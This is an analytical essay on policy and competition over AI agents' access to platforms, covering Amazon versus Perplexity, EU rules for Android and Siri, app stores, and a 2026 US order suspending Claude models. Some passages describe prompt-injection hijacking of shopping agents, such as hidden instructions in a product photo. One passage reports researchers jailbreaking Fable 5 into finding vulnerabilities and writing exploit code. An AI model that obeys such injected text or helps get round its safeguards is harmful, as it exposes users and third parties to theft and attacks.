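*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) treats the dispute as an economic question about who decides whether software may do for people what they may already do in their own accounts. The paper defines a delegation right as an account holder's authority to let an automated proxy use the holder's existing privileges. The user can revoke the permission, and the agent acts in the user's name and can do only what the user could do by hand. The right does not cover scraping, evading security checks or exposing other people's data.

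The model has a user, an agent provider and a platform. Each first makes investments that are useful mainly in this relationship and that no contract can specify in advance. For example, the user might set up a workflow, the provider might adapt its agent to the platform, and the platform might improve fraud detection. They bargain over the resulting value only after investing. The agent may also harm the platform or other people.

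The parties divide the value by the Shapley rule, under which each gets the average of what it adds across every order in which the three could join. In a simple case, let *S* be the value that all three create together, and *w* the value that the user and the agent provider can create without the platform's cooperation. If no other pair and no single party can create any of this value, the shares are

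user = agent provider = *S*/3 + *w*/6, and platform = (*S* − *w*)/3.

If the platform can block the agent completely, *w* is zero and each party gets a third. If the user has a fully protected right to delegate and the platform's cooperation adds nothing more, *w* equals *S* and the user and the provider get half each.

Suppose the provider could spend $4 million on an improvement worth $10 million. With a third of the gain, it would get back $3.3 million and would not invest. With half, it would get back $5 million and would invest. In the first case, the provider holds back because it expects the platform to take too much of the gain once the money is spent, which economists call hold-up. User control reduces hold-up but does not remove it. Even with half the gain, the provider would not spend $6 million on an improvement worth $10 million.

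User control can also leave providers with too little financial reason to pay for safeguards. Suppose a safeguard would cost the provider $1 million and prevent $3 million in fraud, but the provider would bear only $500,000 of that loss. The provider would save $500,000 by leaving the safeguard out.

| Arrangement | Who can refuse the agent | Main weakness in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Platform Control | The platform, for any reason | Users and agent makers invest too little |
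| User Control | The platform cannot refuse an authorized agent | Agent makers invest too little in safety |
| Certified Delegation | The platform, if the agent fails a set standard | Depends on a standard that someone can verify |

Zhang and Xu favor Certified Delegation in many settings. Under this arrangement, an agent that meets requirements such as user authorization, revocability, rate limits and an audit trail gets protected access, and the platform may still refuse other agents. In the fraud example, the provider would add the safeguard if certified access were worth more than the remaining $500,000. They do not claim that this arrangement is always best, since platform control becomes more attractive where an agent could expose other people's data, as on a social network.

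### How well the model fits

Under Platform Control, identifying an agent mainly helps the platform exclude it, which explains why Perplexity hid its agent. Certified Delegation would reward honest identification with access. The model's first result does not fully fit the dispute, because Perplexity kept investing in Comet despite Amazon's objections and got around the barrier within a day. Zhang and Xu allow for such workarounds, which raise *w* even when the platform has a formal veto. They chose the parameter values for their simulations themselves, so the simulations do not show how much investment platforms actually prevent.

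The model has only one platform, so customers cannot switch to a competitor. But a small shop that blocks popular agents may lose sales to one that allows them. Protected access for agents is therefore easier to justify at a dominant store, or for an account that holds years of the user's records.

Deciding what to certify is a more serious difficulty. An auditor can check that a user can revoke an agent's access or that the agent respects a spending limit, but resistance to hijacking is much harder to certify because attackers adapt. A sensible standard would therefore rely mainly on limits outside the model, such as a confirmation that the agent cannot give itself. The certifier should also be independent of the platform, since a store that certifies its rivals' agents would in effect regain its veto over them.

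Certification could also favor large companies. A $20,000 audit would cost two cents per user for a product with a million users, but someone who built an agent for personal use would pay the full amount.

### A home-built agent tries to buy printer ink

Suppose someone has a coding agent write a small program that buys printer ink when the price on Amazon falls below $30. The program uses an AI model running on their PC, controls a browser and shops through their account.

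On a home PC, Windows will normally run an unsigned program that buys ink for its only user, although Smart App Control may block it if the owner has that feature on. Windows would have good reason to refuse the program if it contained known malicious code. Requesting the owner's tax records would also justify refusal, since the program doesn't need them to buy ink, but the owner could meet that objection by running it in a container without access to those records. The lack of other users is only weak evidence about whether the program is safe. On a work PC, the employer could still reasonably refuse to spend time checking it.

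A program that controls the owner's everyday browser profile could reach every account logged in there. Since 2025, Chrome has stopped outside programs from controlling the default profile through its debugging interface, because malware had used it to steal cookies. Outside programs can still control a separate profile, so the owner can create one that is logged in only to Amazon, which limits what a hijacked agent could reach. This restriction is well designed because it blocks a known attack and still lets the owner's program work. A browser that allowed only its maker's own agent to press buttons would be harder to defend on security grounds, since that agent could be hijacked by the same injected instructions.

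When the program visits Amazon, it identifies itself truthfully and signs its requests with a key published on its owner's website. Amazon can verify the signature but doesn't know the signer. It would have good reason to slow or block the program if it sent thousands of requests a minute, or to ask the owner for confirmation by phone if an order was unusually large or had a new delivery address.

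Asking the owner to confirm each purchase would help even against an attack on Amazon's own pages. If a seller hid instructions in a product photo for agents to buy ten cartridges, the owner would see the quantity and could cancel. A signature from a famous AI company would not stop that order. Amazon can make these checks without knowing who built the agent, so an unfamiliar signer justifies lower limits at most. Skipping sponsored products is not a security reason to restrict an agent.

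The owner may face more legal risk than Perplexity did. The Ninth Circuit spared Perplexity because the user, not the toolmaker, had accessed Amazon's computers, but here the owner is both. Goldman asks whether Amazon could bring anti-hacking or other claims against users directly. The judges' worry about criminal liability suggests that they would be reluctant to extend the CFAA to users, but the owner has also accepted Amazon's Conditions of Use. Amazon is unlikely to sue over a purchase of printer ink, and could more easily block the program or close the account.

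## Effects on competition between platforms, app makers and AI companies

Amazon blocks outside shopping agents while offering its own. On phones, Google and Apple similarly set the security rules for outside assistants that compete with their own. These restrictions can reduce hijacking and also drive rivals out, so a restriction that works may still be unfair, and harm to rivals does not prove that security was a pretext.

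### How a protective rule can exclude a rival

Suppose a small company makes a mail assistant for phones, and the maker of the phone's operating system requires every outside assistant to pass a security review before it can read messages. The review catches some badly built products. The small company also has to spend money and time on it, while the operating-system maker's own assistant comes with the phone and can read messages from the first day. Economists call this "raising rivals' costs". Users can be worse off even if the small company survives, because it has to charge more or improve its product more slowly.

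Whether a platform provider profits from making access harder than security requires depends on what disappointed users do. Of every 100 people who want the outside assistant, let *d* be the number who settle for the provider's own and *x* the number who switch to another kind of phone. If the provider earns *a* from each user of its assistant and *p* from each phone owner, obstruction pays when

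*d* × *a* > *x* × *p*.

Suppose a provider blocks a rival assistant. 60 users settle for the provider's own assistant, earning it $20 each, and 5 leave, costing it $100 each. The provider gains $1,200 and loses $500. If 15 users left, it would lose $1,500 and do better by letting the rival in. Anything that makes switching harder therefore weakens the provider's reason to keep its security rules narrow. Assistants themselves make switching harder, because a new one has to learn the user's habits and be given access to every account.

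The burdens also add up when one company owns several layers, even if each rule is reasonable by itself. A company launching an Android assistant in Europe in late 2027 will probably have to register its identity with Google and get people to install its app, most likely through Google's store. It will need Google's certification to control other apps. Some of those apps may then refuse to run beside it, because Google's attestation service can warn them about software that controls the screen. If the company lost a tenth of its remaining potential users at each of these four steps, it would end up with about 66% of the original number (0.9⁴). It would keep more if the steps put off mostly the same people.

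### Telling exclusion from protection

A company's motives are hard to establish, but its rules have effects that outsiders could check.

| What to observe | Suggests protection | Suggests exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's own agent | It passes the same tests and obeys the same limits | It is exempt |
| Losses from attacks | They fall after the rule takes effect | They stay the same while rivals lose users |
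| Products the provider refuses | They do worse in security tests than those it accepts | They do about as well |
| Narrower rules | They fail to stop the attack | They would work, but the provider has not adopted them |
| New features | Rivals get them when the provider's agent does | Rivals wait |

A security rule could reduce theft but also harm competition if it exempts the provider's own agent. In that case, the sensible remedy is to end the exemption and keep the rule.

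When a restriction is justified by the risk of hijacking, the provider's own agent is the most informative case to check, because researchers have hijacked Microsoft's and Google's assistants too. If prompt injection justifies limiting ChatGPT's access to messages, the same limit should apply to Gemini and Siri.

### "Strictly necessary and proportionate"

The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022), or DMA, regulates "gatekeepers", large companies that other businesses depend on to reach customers. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, decides which companies qualify. Article 6(7) requires a gatekeeper to give other companies free access to the operating-system features that its own services use.

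The gatekeeper may still take "strictly necessary and proportionate measures" to protect the integrity of its system, but it must justify them. A measure is not strictly necessary if a less restrictive one would be equally effective. For example, a gatekeeper would struggle to justify banning outside assistants from sending email if requiring approval for new addresses would stop the same attacks.

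A harder legal problem is what "integrity" covers. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) describes an earlier decision about Apple, in which the Commission found that lawmakers had considered cybersecurity and data protection as justifications and had rejected them in favor of integrity alone. The Commission added that a gatekeeper could not refuse other companies simply because it did not trust them. On that narrow reading, a hijacked assistant that forwards a month of mail might not count as a threat to integrity, because it can do so without altering the operating system.

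### Rival assistants on Android

On July 16, 2026, the European Commission adopted binding measures on rival AI assistants' access to Android. According to the Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, about 60% of European mobile users have Android devices, and Gemini had almost exclusive use of many of the features an assistant needs. The decision covers 11 features and allows Google to set eligibility conditions for five of them.

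| Purpose | Features open to any assistant the user chooses | Features for which Google may require certification |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the assistant | Home button; wake word | – |
| Understanding the user's situation | Live input from the microphone, camera and screen | Data that apps store on the phone; suggestions based on context |
| Acting | – | Tasks inside other apps; control of the screen; system settings |
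| Running | Google's on-device models; the company's own on-device models; background operation | – |

Google must publish draft certification terms by February 1, 2027, and accept applications from May 1. Each assessment can take no more than four weeks. Google must open the features by August 1, 2027, but it has another year to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at once. If it gives Gemini new functions within these features, it must give them to rivals at the same time.

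Wolters Kluwer argues that certification gives Google back the control that the Commission had refused Apple. The Commission says that independent third parties will certify assistants alongside Google, but Google approves those certifiers, can revoke a certification and appoints the body that hears appeals. Google can also temporarily suspend an assistant if it has consistent evidence of serious harm to users. The April draft of the measures contained no certification scheme. Wolters Kluwer thinks the most likely explanation is that the Commission came to see agents as riskier than the connected devices in the Apple case.

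That would be a reasonable change of view, because the five restricted features are the ones a hijacked assistant would use to collect private data and act on it. They are also the features a rival most needs to compete with Gemini, so whether the scheme is fair depends on how Google tests applicants.

One permitted condition is that an assistant be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", but this sets no pass mark. Measured hijacking rates depend heavily on the attacker's strength, so Google could in effect decide whether a rival passes by choosing the attacker used in the test. Testing Gemini the same way and publishing both scores would largely remove that problem.

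The decision carries no fines because proceedings of this kind only specify how a gatekeeper must comply, as the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) explains. Penalties would require a separate investigation.

In a pending appeal to the EU's General Court, Google argues that the order would weaken privacy safeguards and create security risks (Telecompaper, *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data*). It also argues that Android is already open to other services (Euronews, *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'*, 2026). Users can already install other assistants, but Android is much less open in what it lets those assistants do. The order could let people choose ChatGPT as their preferred assistant and start it by voice (Sood, *Google is pushing back against opening up Android AI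 and Search*, 2026).

### Siri AI and the Trusted System Agent

In response to the same duty, Apple announced on June 8, 2026, that Siri AI, its rebuilt assistant, would not come to iPhones and iPads in the EU with that year's software. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) says that regulators wanted any outside assistant to have nearly unlimited access to the device, including the ability to send messages and make purchases. It cites research showing that attackers can hijack AI systems to steal passwords and photos.

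Apple says it offered to let other assistants safely use the same features as Siri AI through an intermediary called the Trusted System Agent. It would have introduced the intermediary gradually over 18 months, while Siri AI was already available. Apple says the Commission refused the offer.

The Commission says Apple asked for a blanket exemption, which the law does not offer, according to MacRumors' *EU Says Decision Not to Launch Siri AI in Europe Is Apple's* (2026). A Commission spokesperson, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads*, said Apple had been unable to develop solutions that met EU privacy and security standards. Both sides may be describing the same offer, an 18-month head start for Siri AI, which Apple could see as a rollout plan and the Commission as a temporary exemption.

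An intermediary is a sound idea in principle because it could check the recipient of a message or the amount of a payment. But in its announcement, Apple described the intermediary as a route for other assistants and did not say that Siri AI would have to use it. An exemption for Siri AI would be hard to justify, because it would read the same malicious emails as its rivals.

Apple does offer Siri AI on Macs in the EU. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital services* (2026), the Commission's designation of Apple covered iOS, the App Store and the Safari browser, but not the Mac's operating system. This fits Apple's account that it objects to opening the iPhone to others. The duty also has a drawback, because European iPhone owners have gone without a feature available elsewhere. mobiFlip's *Apple und Siri AI in der EU* (2026) suggests that Siri AI may have been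 unfinished and that Apple found the EU a convenient culprit.

The dispute has since cooled. In October, Apple said it was working constructively with the EU to find a way forward (Schwuchow, 2026, *Apple äußert sich zu Siri AI in der EU*). By early November, there were second-hand reports that the talks were going better than Apple's public statements implied. mobiFlip expects a launch in spring 2027, but that is a guess.

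Apple has not yet obtained a ruling on whether the interoperability duty is lawful. In July 2026, the General Court upheld Apple's status as a gatekeeper for iOS and the App Store. It declined to consider Apple's challenge to the duty, which was not the legal basis for that status.

### App stores on the iPhone

Fees and security checks are easier to separate in app stores. On August 18, Apple (2026) announced new EU terms, effective October 1. Developers now owe Apple 5% of digital sales from apps distributed outside its App Store, instead of a fee per installation. Wolters Kluwer's *Progress at the Expense of Accountability* gives the old fee as €0.50 for a user's first installation each year. The two charges are equal when an app makes €10 in digital sales per user per year. Developers now owe nothing for a free app with no digital sales, and €1 per user if annual sales are €20 per user.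 The old fee applied only to developers with very large numbers of installations, so some small sellers may now pay more.

The commission does nothing for security, but Notarization, a basic review that Apple still requires for every app distributed outside its store, does have a security purpose. Apple argues that nobody oversees apps distributed over the web, so a malicious developer could harm users for a long time before anyone noticed. In its *Complaint against Apple Digital Markets Act* (2025), the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 asked the European Commission to investigate Notarization. A quick malware check that applies to everyone would be much easier to defend than a review that Apple could use to reject apps for business reasons.

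Apple also widened the list of organizations that may run a store or distribute apps from a website. Nonprofits and companies with venture funding or audited accounts now qualify, but a programmer working alone has no obvious way to do so.

The Commission welcomed the terms and said it would monitor how Apple applied them, according to The Next Web (2026). Wolters Kluwer objects that the two sides settled the matter in private. Without a published decision, rivals cannot see why the Commission accepted the terms or challenge its reasoning in court.

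Apple also allowed rival app stores on the iPhone in Brazil in June 2026 after an antitrust settlement, and an Australian court has ordered it to do the same there from March 2027. The UK regulator took a lighter approach in February by accepting commitments from Apple and Google, as Steptoe's *The United Kingdom Competition and Markets Authority Demurs From Imposing Conduct Requirements* explains.

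### Epic v. Google and registered stores

Epic Games sued Google in 2020 after Google removed Epic's game Fortnite from the Play Store. A jury found that Google had run an illegal app-store monopoly. In October 2024, Judge James Donato ordered Google to carry rival stores inside Google Play and give them access to its catalog of apps. According to Fortune (2024), Google had said it would need 12 to 16 months to design safeguards against malicious software in those stores, but the judge gave it until November. The Ninth Circuit upheld the order. JURIST's *US Ninth Circuit affirms antitrust verdict against Google* reports that the court also upheld a limit on what Google may charge rival stores, because high fees could have defeated the remedy.

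Epic and Google later settled and asked for a milder order. Donato was unconvinced and told them in January 2026, "I haven't seen anything change, other than a deal" (Eslinger (2026), in *Google, Epic Fight Uphill To Tweak App Antitrust Injunction*). They withdrew the request in July, according to MacRumors' *Google and Epic Abandon Injunction Modification Request* (2026).

Since July 22, rival US app stores have been able to offer apps from the Google Play catalog unless the developer opts out. Google says its content policies do not govern these stores. RevenueCat, which handles subscriptions for app developers, says people can now find a rival store by searching Google Play, whereas before they had to find it on the web, change a setting and click through warnings. RevenueCat also says a store pays $5,000 to join and $5,000 a year, although MacRumors mentions only the annual fee. Google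 still collects its service fee on purchases in the catalog apps, so rival stores have little room to undercut Google on price.

Google plans to offer a voluntary program, Registered App Stores, outside the US. Engadget's *Google ends its 30 percent app store fee* reported that the program would start with a major Android release by the end of 2026. According to 9to5Google, registered stores will be easier to install, and the restrictions on unregistered stores will stay the same.

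The program should help small stores that are willing to register. On its own, it would leave stores that refuse no worse off, but developer verification will extend to independent stores in 2027. F-Droid will not register other people's apps as its own, so it could then face more obstacles while its registered competitors face fewer.

### Would developer verification pass the DMA's test?

F-Droid objects to developer verification, and GrapheneOS argues that Play Integrity protects Google's business. No competition authority appears to have ruled on either system.

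Google could have difficulty defending developer verification under Article 6(4) of the DMA, which covers outside apps and stores. The article lets a gatekeeper take strictly necessary and proportionate measures to protect the integrity of the device or operating system. For measures that protect users' security more generally, it seems to allow only settings that are off by default. Developer verification is on by default, and Google justifies it mainly as a way to protect users from fraud.

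Google could argue that registration protects the phone's integrity, because fraudulent apps often take control of the phone. This argument is partly persuasive for banking malware, but Google's Singapore pilot blocked only apps that requested sensitive permissions, which suggests that a narrower rule might be enough. To show that registration is necessary, Google would need evidence that the narrower rule let through substantial fraud that registration would stop.

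### Anthropic's limit on outside tools

AI companies can also control access to their models. In April 2026, Anthropic stopped letting customers use flat-price Claude subscriptions to run outside agents such as OpenClaw. Customers could still connect those agents to Claude if they paid by usage. Anthropic said it had to manage limited capacity and that the subscriptions were not built for the way these tools use its models.

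That reason concerns cost, not hijacking. It is plausible, because an agent that runs all day can use far more computing power than a person typing questions, and a flat price works only if most subscribers use much less than the maximum. But subscriptions continued to cover Anthropic's own coding agent, Claude Code. If a subscription costs $100 and a customer's work would cost $300 at usage prices, the customer would pay $200 more to do that work with an outside tool than with Claude Code, even if the outside tool is free.

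A limit on computing that applied equally to every tool would also protect capacity, without favoring Anthropic's own tool. Anthropic could respond that its tool does the same work with less computing, and could show this with usage figures.

Anthropic has less power over OpenClaw's users than Google has over Android owners. OpenClaw's users can switch the agent to another company's model, or to an open-weight one, and keep their computer and files. The duties in the EU's Digital Markets Act do not apply to Anthropic, because the European Commission has not designated it as a gatekeeper.

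### The case for common rules and limited access

Having no rules could also favor large companies. Few people can judge whether an unfamiliar assistant is safe, so a cautious person will choose Google's or OpenAI's. A safety certificate would help a small company more than a famous one, if the small company could afford it and users trusted it.

Some of Google's competitors also support developer verification. Samsung, Xiaomi and four other phone makers are taking part through their own stores, and Google's *Expanding Android developer verification in 2027* describes more than a year of joint preparation with app distributors and others. This support suggests that the rule does not serve only Google. It is weaker evidence that small stores will do well, since a phone maker's store comes preinstalled and may gain when downloading apps from the web becomes harder. These phone makers also rely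 on Google for the certified version of Android. The EU's top court recently upheld a €4.1 billion fine on Google for abusing its dominance through Android licensing, according to Law360's *EU Top Court Upholds €4.1B Google Android Fine*.

Apple and Google are right that forced access can create new ways to attack a phone. If someone gives three assistants permission to read messages and control apps, an attacker only needs to hijack the weakest one. But if more assistants were in use, fewer attacks would probably work on everybody at once.

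Agents might also weaken the incumbents without help from regulators. If an assistant can order from any shop, the choice of apps on the home screen matters less. A coding agent can write a substitute for an app that exists only on a rival's phone, and another agent could move years of records to a new service. In the earlier formula, this would raise *x*, the number of people who leave, and make obstruction less profitable. But agents can do these things only if the operating system and websites give them access. The company whose assistant people come to rely on could also become the next gatekeeper.

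### What is measured and what is predicted

Market shares are the firmest evidence. According to ProMarket, Android runs on nearly three in four phones worldwide and about 40% of those in the US. These figures show how many people a platform's rule can affect, but not how many rivals it has excluded. The Epic verdict established that Google unlawfully held back rival app stores, but it did not show that any particular security warning was unnecessary.

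There is little evidence on entry and exit. Amazon closed its app store for Android phones in 2025, despite the company's resources. The store had been nearly as safe as Google Play in 2019, so safety was evidently not enough to keep it going, but the closure could have had many causes. The fees small developers pay are known, but the time they spend on registration and the number of users they lose at a warning screen are mostly unknown. Predictions that certification will shut out rival assistants, or that open access will cause a wave of hijackings, are untested because Google has not yet had to open the features.

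From August 2027, rival assistants should have access on European Android phones that they may lack elsewhere. Researchers could then compare Europe with similar countries, tracking how many people use each assistant and how much money and data its users lose to hijacking. If losses rose mainly where access had opened, Google's and Apple's warnings would look justified. If rivals gained users and losses did not rise, the earlier restrictions would have protected Gemini's position more than its users. Researchers can already make the same comparison for app stores, because US phones gained easier access to rival stores in July 2026, before phones in most other countries.

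## User autonomy and who sets the rules for AI behavior

Competition gives people a choice of products, but their autonomy also depends on what they can do with the product they choose. A phone owner could have ten assistants available and still be unable to install one that a friend wrote, or to make any of the ten do something its developer forbids. Lockdown measures affect three separate freedoms: running the software one chooses, publishing software anonymously, and directing one's own agent.

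### Running, publishing and directing

Developer verification and employers' lists of unwanted apps directly limit what people can run. Remote attestation limits it indirectly, because someone who installs an alternative operating system may lose access to their bank's app. An override on the device restores most of the freedom to choose what to run. For example, once an owner has completed Android's advanced flow, an unregistered app runs as well as any other. But the override does not require the bank to accept the phone.

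Anonymous publishing is harder to protect. Keep Android Open's *Your phone is about to stop being yours* argues that malware authors can register with Google while dissidents often cannot. The campaign exaggerates when it says there is "no opt-out", since it goes on to describe the nine-step advanced flow. But only the person installing the app can complete those steps. If 10,000 people want an anonymous developer's app for recording police violence, and one in twenty completes the process, the developer reaches 500 of them. Google's free account for hobbyists requires no identity document, but it covers far too few devices for an audience of this size. A website could reach the rest without Google's registration if the app's functions work in a browser.

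An override on the device is least useful to people who want to direct their own agent, because most refusals happen on companies' computers. A cloud provider can limit which agents read a mailbox, a shop can block an agent, and a model's developer can stop the model from answering. People who run an open-weight model at home no longer depend on the developer for access, but the shop and the cloud provider can still restrict their agent.

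### The autonomy case for restriction

The best argument for lockdowns also appeals to autonomy. Someone whose hijacked assistant empties their bank account has lost control of both their computer and their money. Waiting a day to install an unregistered app is a small loss by comparison. The right to change a setting does little for the many people who never open the settings menu, and a warning may not help someone when a scammer on the phone has an explanation ready for every screen. The owner's consent is also not enough when other people bear the damage, as when a hijacked agent sends scam messages to everyone in the owner's address book.

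People heed security warnings more often than this argument suggests. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt studied more than 25 million warnings shown by Chrome and Firefox. People continued past about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and about a quarter of Chrome's. For warnings about a site's security certificate, they continued past a third of Firefox's and 70% of Chrome's. Some of the difference between the browsers may come from differences in their users, but it suggests that a warning's design strongly affects whether people heed it.

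These results are old and come from ordinary browsing, where nobody was coaching the user, so they are weak evidence about phone scams. Google designed Android's one-day wait for these scams, but no figures appear to be public on how many victims give up during the wait and how many complete the process.

Defaults seem powerful. Android allowed manual installation in 2019, yet Kotzias and colleagues traced only 0.7% of installations to package installers, though many people may have found everything they wanted in Google Play. Still, if most people keep the default, it protects them even when an override exists, which weakens the case for removing the override.

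Suppose scammers try to persuade 1,000 people to install a fake banking app. If 200 install it despite a one-click warning, but only 20 do so after a one-day wait, the wait prevents 180 more thefts than the warning would. Abolishing the override would prevent another 20, but it would also take the choice away from every owner with a good reason to use it. If 150 people still installed the app after the wait, the case for abolishing the override would be much stronger, so Google should publish the real numbers.

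Harm to others justifies limiting what a compromised machine can do to them. A mail service can slow down an account that suddenly sends thousands of messages, and an internet provider can disconnect a computer that is attacking a hospital's website. Neither needs to know which programs the owner has installed. The robbery argument supports whichever measure would stop the robbery. If an attacker hijacks a legitimate assistant, containment or a confirmation before payment would stop the theft, but developer verification would not.

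Some people would also choose a stricter lock for themselves. A man who has lost money to two scams might ask his daughter to approve any new app on his phone. He chooses to give up some control, and the lock doesn't affect anyone else's phone.

### Who writes an agent's rules

A user's instructions are only one of the sets of rules that govern an agent.

| Rule-maker | How the rules take effect | What the user can do about an unwanted rule |
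|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training, standing instructions, and classifiers that block requests | Switch to another model |
| Operating-system maker | Permissions, certification and default settings | Use an override, if there is one, or change devices |
| Employer | Settings on work devices and accounts | Ask the administrator |
| Website | Terms of service, blocks and confirmation steps | Use another site, or do the task by hand |
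| State | Laws, and orders to any of the others | Go to court, or seek a change in the law |

A developer's rules can be very specific. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's instructions on how Claude should discuss a government order that took two Claude models offline in June 2026. If a user asks, Claude should confirm what happened and give a fair account of the export controls without offering opinions. This is a reasonable instruction for a dispute to which Anthropic was a party. People can read this instruction and judge it, but a slanted one kept secret would be much harder to notice.

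The parties that set rules for an AI agent can easily disagree. Suppose a Canadian software tester works in Texas for a small online shop. In mid-June 2026, she asks an agent on her work laptop to look for security flaws in the shop's checkout page. The agent runs on Claude Fable 5, and a payment company hosts the page.

Her employer wants the test and has approved the agent. Windows enforces the employer's policy, which allows the agent to reach the checkout page. The payment company forbids automated testing without permission, because the same server handles other shops' customers. Anthropic's classifier may block the request, since an attacker could make an identical one. The US government has just barred foreign nationals from using the model.

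Nobody has ranked these rules, and each party controls something the agent needs, so in practice the strictest rule applies. The payment company's refusal is the best justified, because it protects people who never agreed to the test, and the tester can ask the company for permission. Anthropic cannot tell from her request that she is authorized, though it could offer a way for her employer to vouch for her. The government's rule depends on her nationality, not on whether the test is legitimate. She can get around Anthropic's and the government's restrictions by switching to a model that the order does not cover and whose developer allows the work, but she could not do so if every capable model had the same restrictions.

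### How a control point becomes a lever for governments

A government that wants to stop a program on open PCs has to find everyone who distributes it, and even then installed copies keep working. If one company can block the program on every device, the government only has to persuade that company. The company may fear prosecution or the loss of government contracts, and it can comply within hours. The people who lose the program take no part in these discussions.

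The same power has legitimate uses. A company that can disable a banking trojan on a million phones in an afternoon will prevent many thefts, and a court may have good reason to order it to do so. The danger depends on how easily officials can use this power without showing evidence or facing a prompt challenge.

#### The June 2026 order

| Date in 2026 | What happened to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
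|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to selected partners |
| June 12 | The US government bars all foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic disables them for everyone |
| June 26 | The government clears Mythos 5 for a set of US organizations |
| June 30 | The government lifts the restrictions |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

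*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (Bloomberg, 2026) reports that a US official confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department. The order applied to foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter cited national security authorities without specifying the concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so Americans lost access too.

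Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. The concern was therefore that users would jailbreak and misuse the model themselves, not that attackers would hijack someone else's agent.

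Anthropic tested other models and found that weaker ones could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could also write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the government published little to counter it. The government did have some reason to worry, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model that Anthropic describes as better than any other at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and only the safeguards kept the public from using those abilities.

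The restrictions lasted 18 days, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that they eased first for what the Commerce Department called "certain trusted partners". To end them, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government and cooperate on protocols for future models. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the power to reimpose them if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to meet its commitments. This gave Anthropic a reason to satisfy the department on matters that no statute covered.

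Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but flags more harmless coding requests. Blocked requests go to the older Claude Opus 4.8, which was the weak point in September's coding test of Fable 5.1. The classifier, which Anthropic added under government pressure, may therefore have made some agents easier to hijack, although nobody has measured how much of the effect comes from it.

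Some European lawmakers called the US government's power a "kill switch", according to Sobhan. The same month, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a transparent process set out in law.

Blockchain Commons, which promotes digital tools that people control themselves, takes a more radical position, arguing that a capability that depends on someone's approval is a permission, not a right, and that people should own the model, the hardware and the keys. It admits that the immediate disruption was minor, because the models were days old and Anthropic's other models still worked. It also expects identity checks to follow, which is plausible, since a company that could verify nationality could have kept serving Americans. Ownership would protect people against a recall, but it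 also creates a security risk, because nobody can withdraw every copy of a downloaded model if someone discovers a serious flaw in it.

#### Apple's removal of Eyes Up

Governments can also use informal pressure. The app Eyes Up archives user-submitted videos of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) operations. Apple approved it in August 2025, then removed it in early October along with ICEBlock, a better-known app that alerts people to ICE officers nearby.

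The Justice Department contacted Apple about ICEBlock and similar apps before Apple removed them, according to *Apple pulls ICE tracking apps after Trump admin request* (Kapoor, 2025). In September, a gunman fired on an ICE building in Dallas, killing two detainees, and officials said he had used such apps beforehand. Apple said it acted on information from law enforcement about safety risks. That explanation fits ICEBlock better than Eyes Up, whose developer, Mark Hodges, says it gives no real-time locations. Apple told his company that the app broke a rule against "defamatory, discriminatory, or mean-spirited content".

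Hodges and the creator of a Facebook group sued the officials. In April 2026 a federal judge found that the officials' "thinly veiled threats" had probably violated the First Amendment. But the judge could not order Apple to restore the app, as the law professor Goldman (2026) points out in *The Federal Government Used Jawboning to Censor ICE Transparency Initiatives*. The Indianapolis Focal's *Trump administration backs off effort to censor Indiana man's ICE monitoring app* (2026) reports that the government agreed in November to a permanent ban on such pressure. Apple had rejected Hodges's own appeal.

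Apple still defends the removals, saying that concerns about officers' safety, including concerns from the administration, prompted them (Sellers, 2026, *Apple says it removed the ICEBlock app over fears of agents’ safety*). Representative Jamie Raskin challenged that explanation in a September letter (Mendes, 2026, *Apple faces renewed scrutiny over removal of ICEBlock from the App Store*).

Eyes Up depended less on Apple than ICEBlock did. People can still get Eyes Up from its website and Google Play. ICEBlock had no website or Android version, so Tsai (2025), in *ICEBlock Removed From the App Store*, expected the removal to end the app eventually. Existing copies would keep working, but they would get no updates and could not move to a new phone. Distribution outside Apple's control therefore protected Eyes Up sooner than the lawsuit did. On Android, a government could similarly press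 Google to cancel a developer's registration, and the advanced flow would then be an important alternative way to install that developer's apps.

### Nottingham's argument about bargaining

Users can see when an assistant refuses a request, but they might never find out if its maker accepted money from a store to favor that store's products. In *What's Missing in the ‘Agentic’ Story*, Mark Nottingham, who has long worked on internet standards, asks what would make an agent represent its user's interests.

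His model is the web browser, which engineers call a "user agent". If people had to negotiate with each site themselves, they would lose, because sites have far more bargaining power and people get exhausted and give up. He cites cookie banners as proof. A browser settles the terms once for all its users. For example, a site cannot read the files on a visitor's disk, even by putting more pressure on less experienced visitors. Sites benefit too, because they can predict how browsers will display their pages. Browser makers and other parties negotiate these terms openly in standards bodies, and users who dislike one browser can choose another.

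AI agents have no comparable role. No common standard defines what an agent may do, so users have little assurance that it works for them, and sites don't know what will happen to the data they provide. Nottingham expects agents to do well inside companies, where contracts take the place of a standard, but he expects the lack of trust to hold them back elsewhere. The ongoing court dispute between Amazon and Perplexity fits this account because it concerns terms that no standard had settled.

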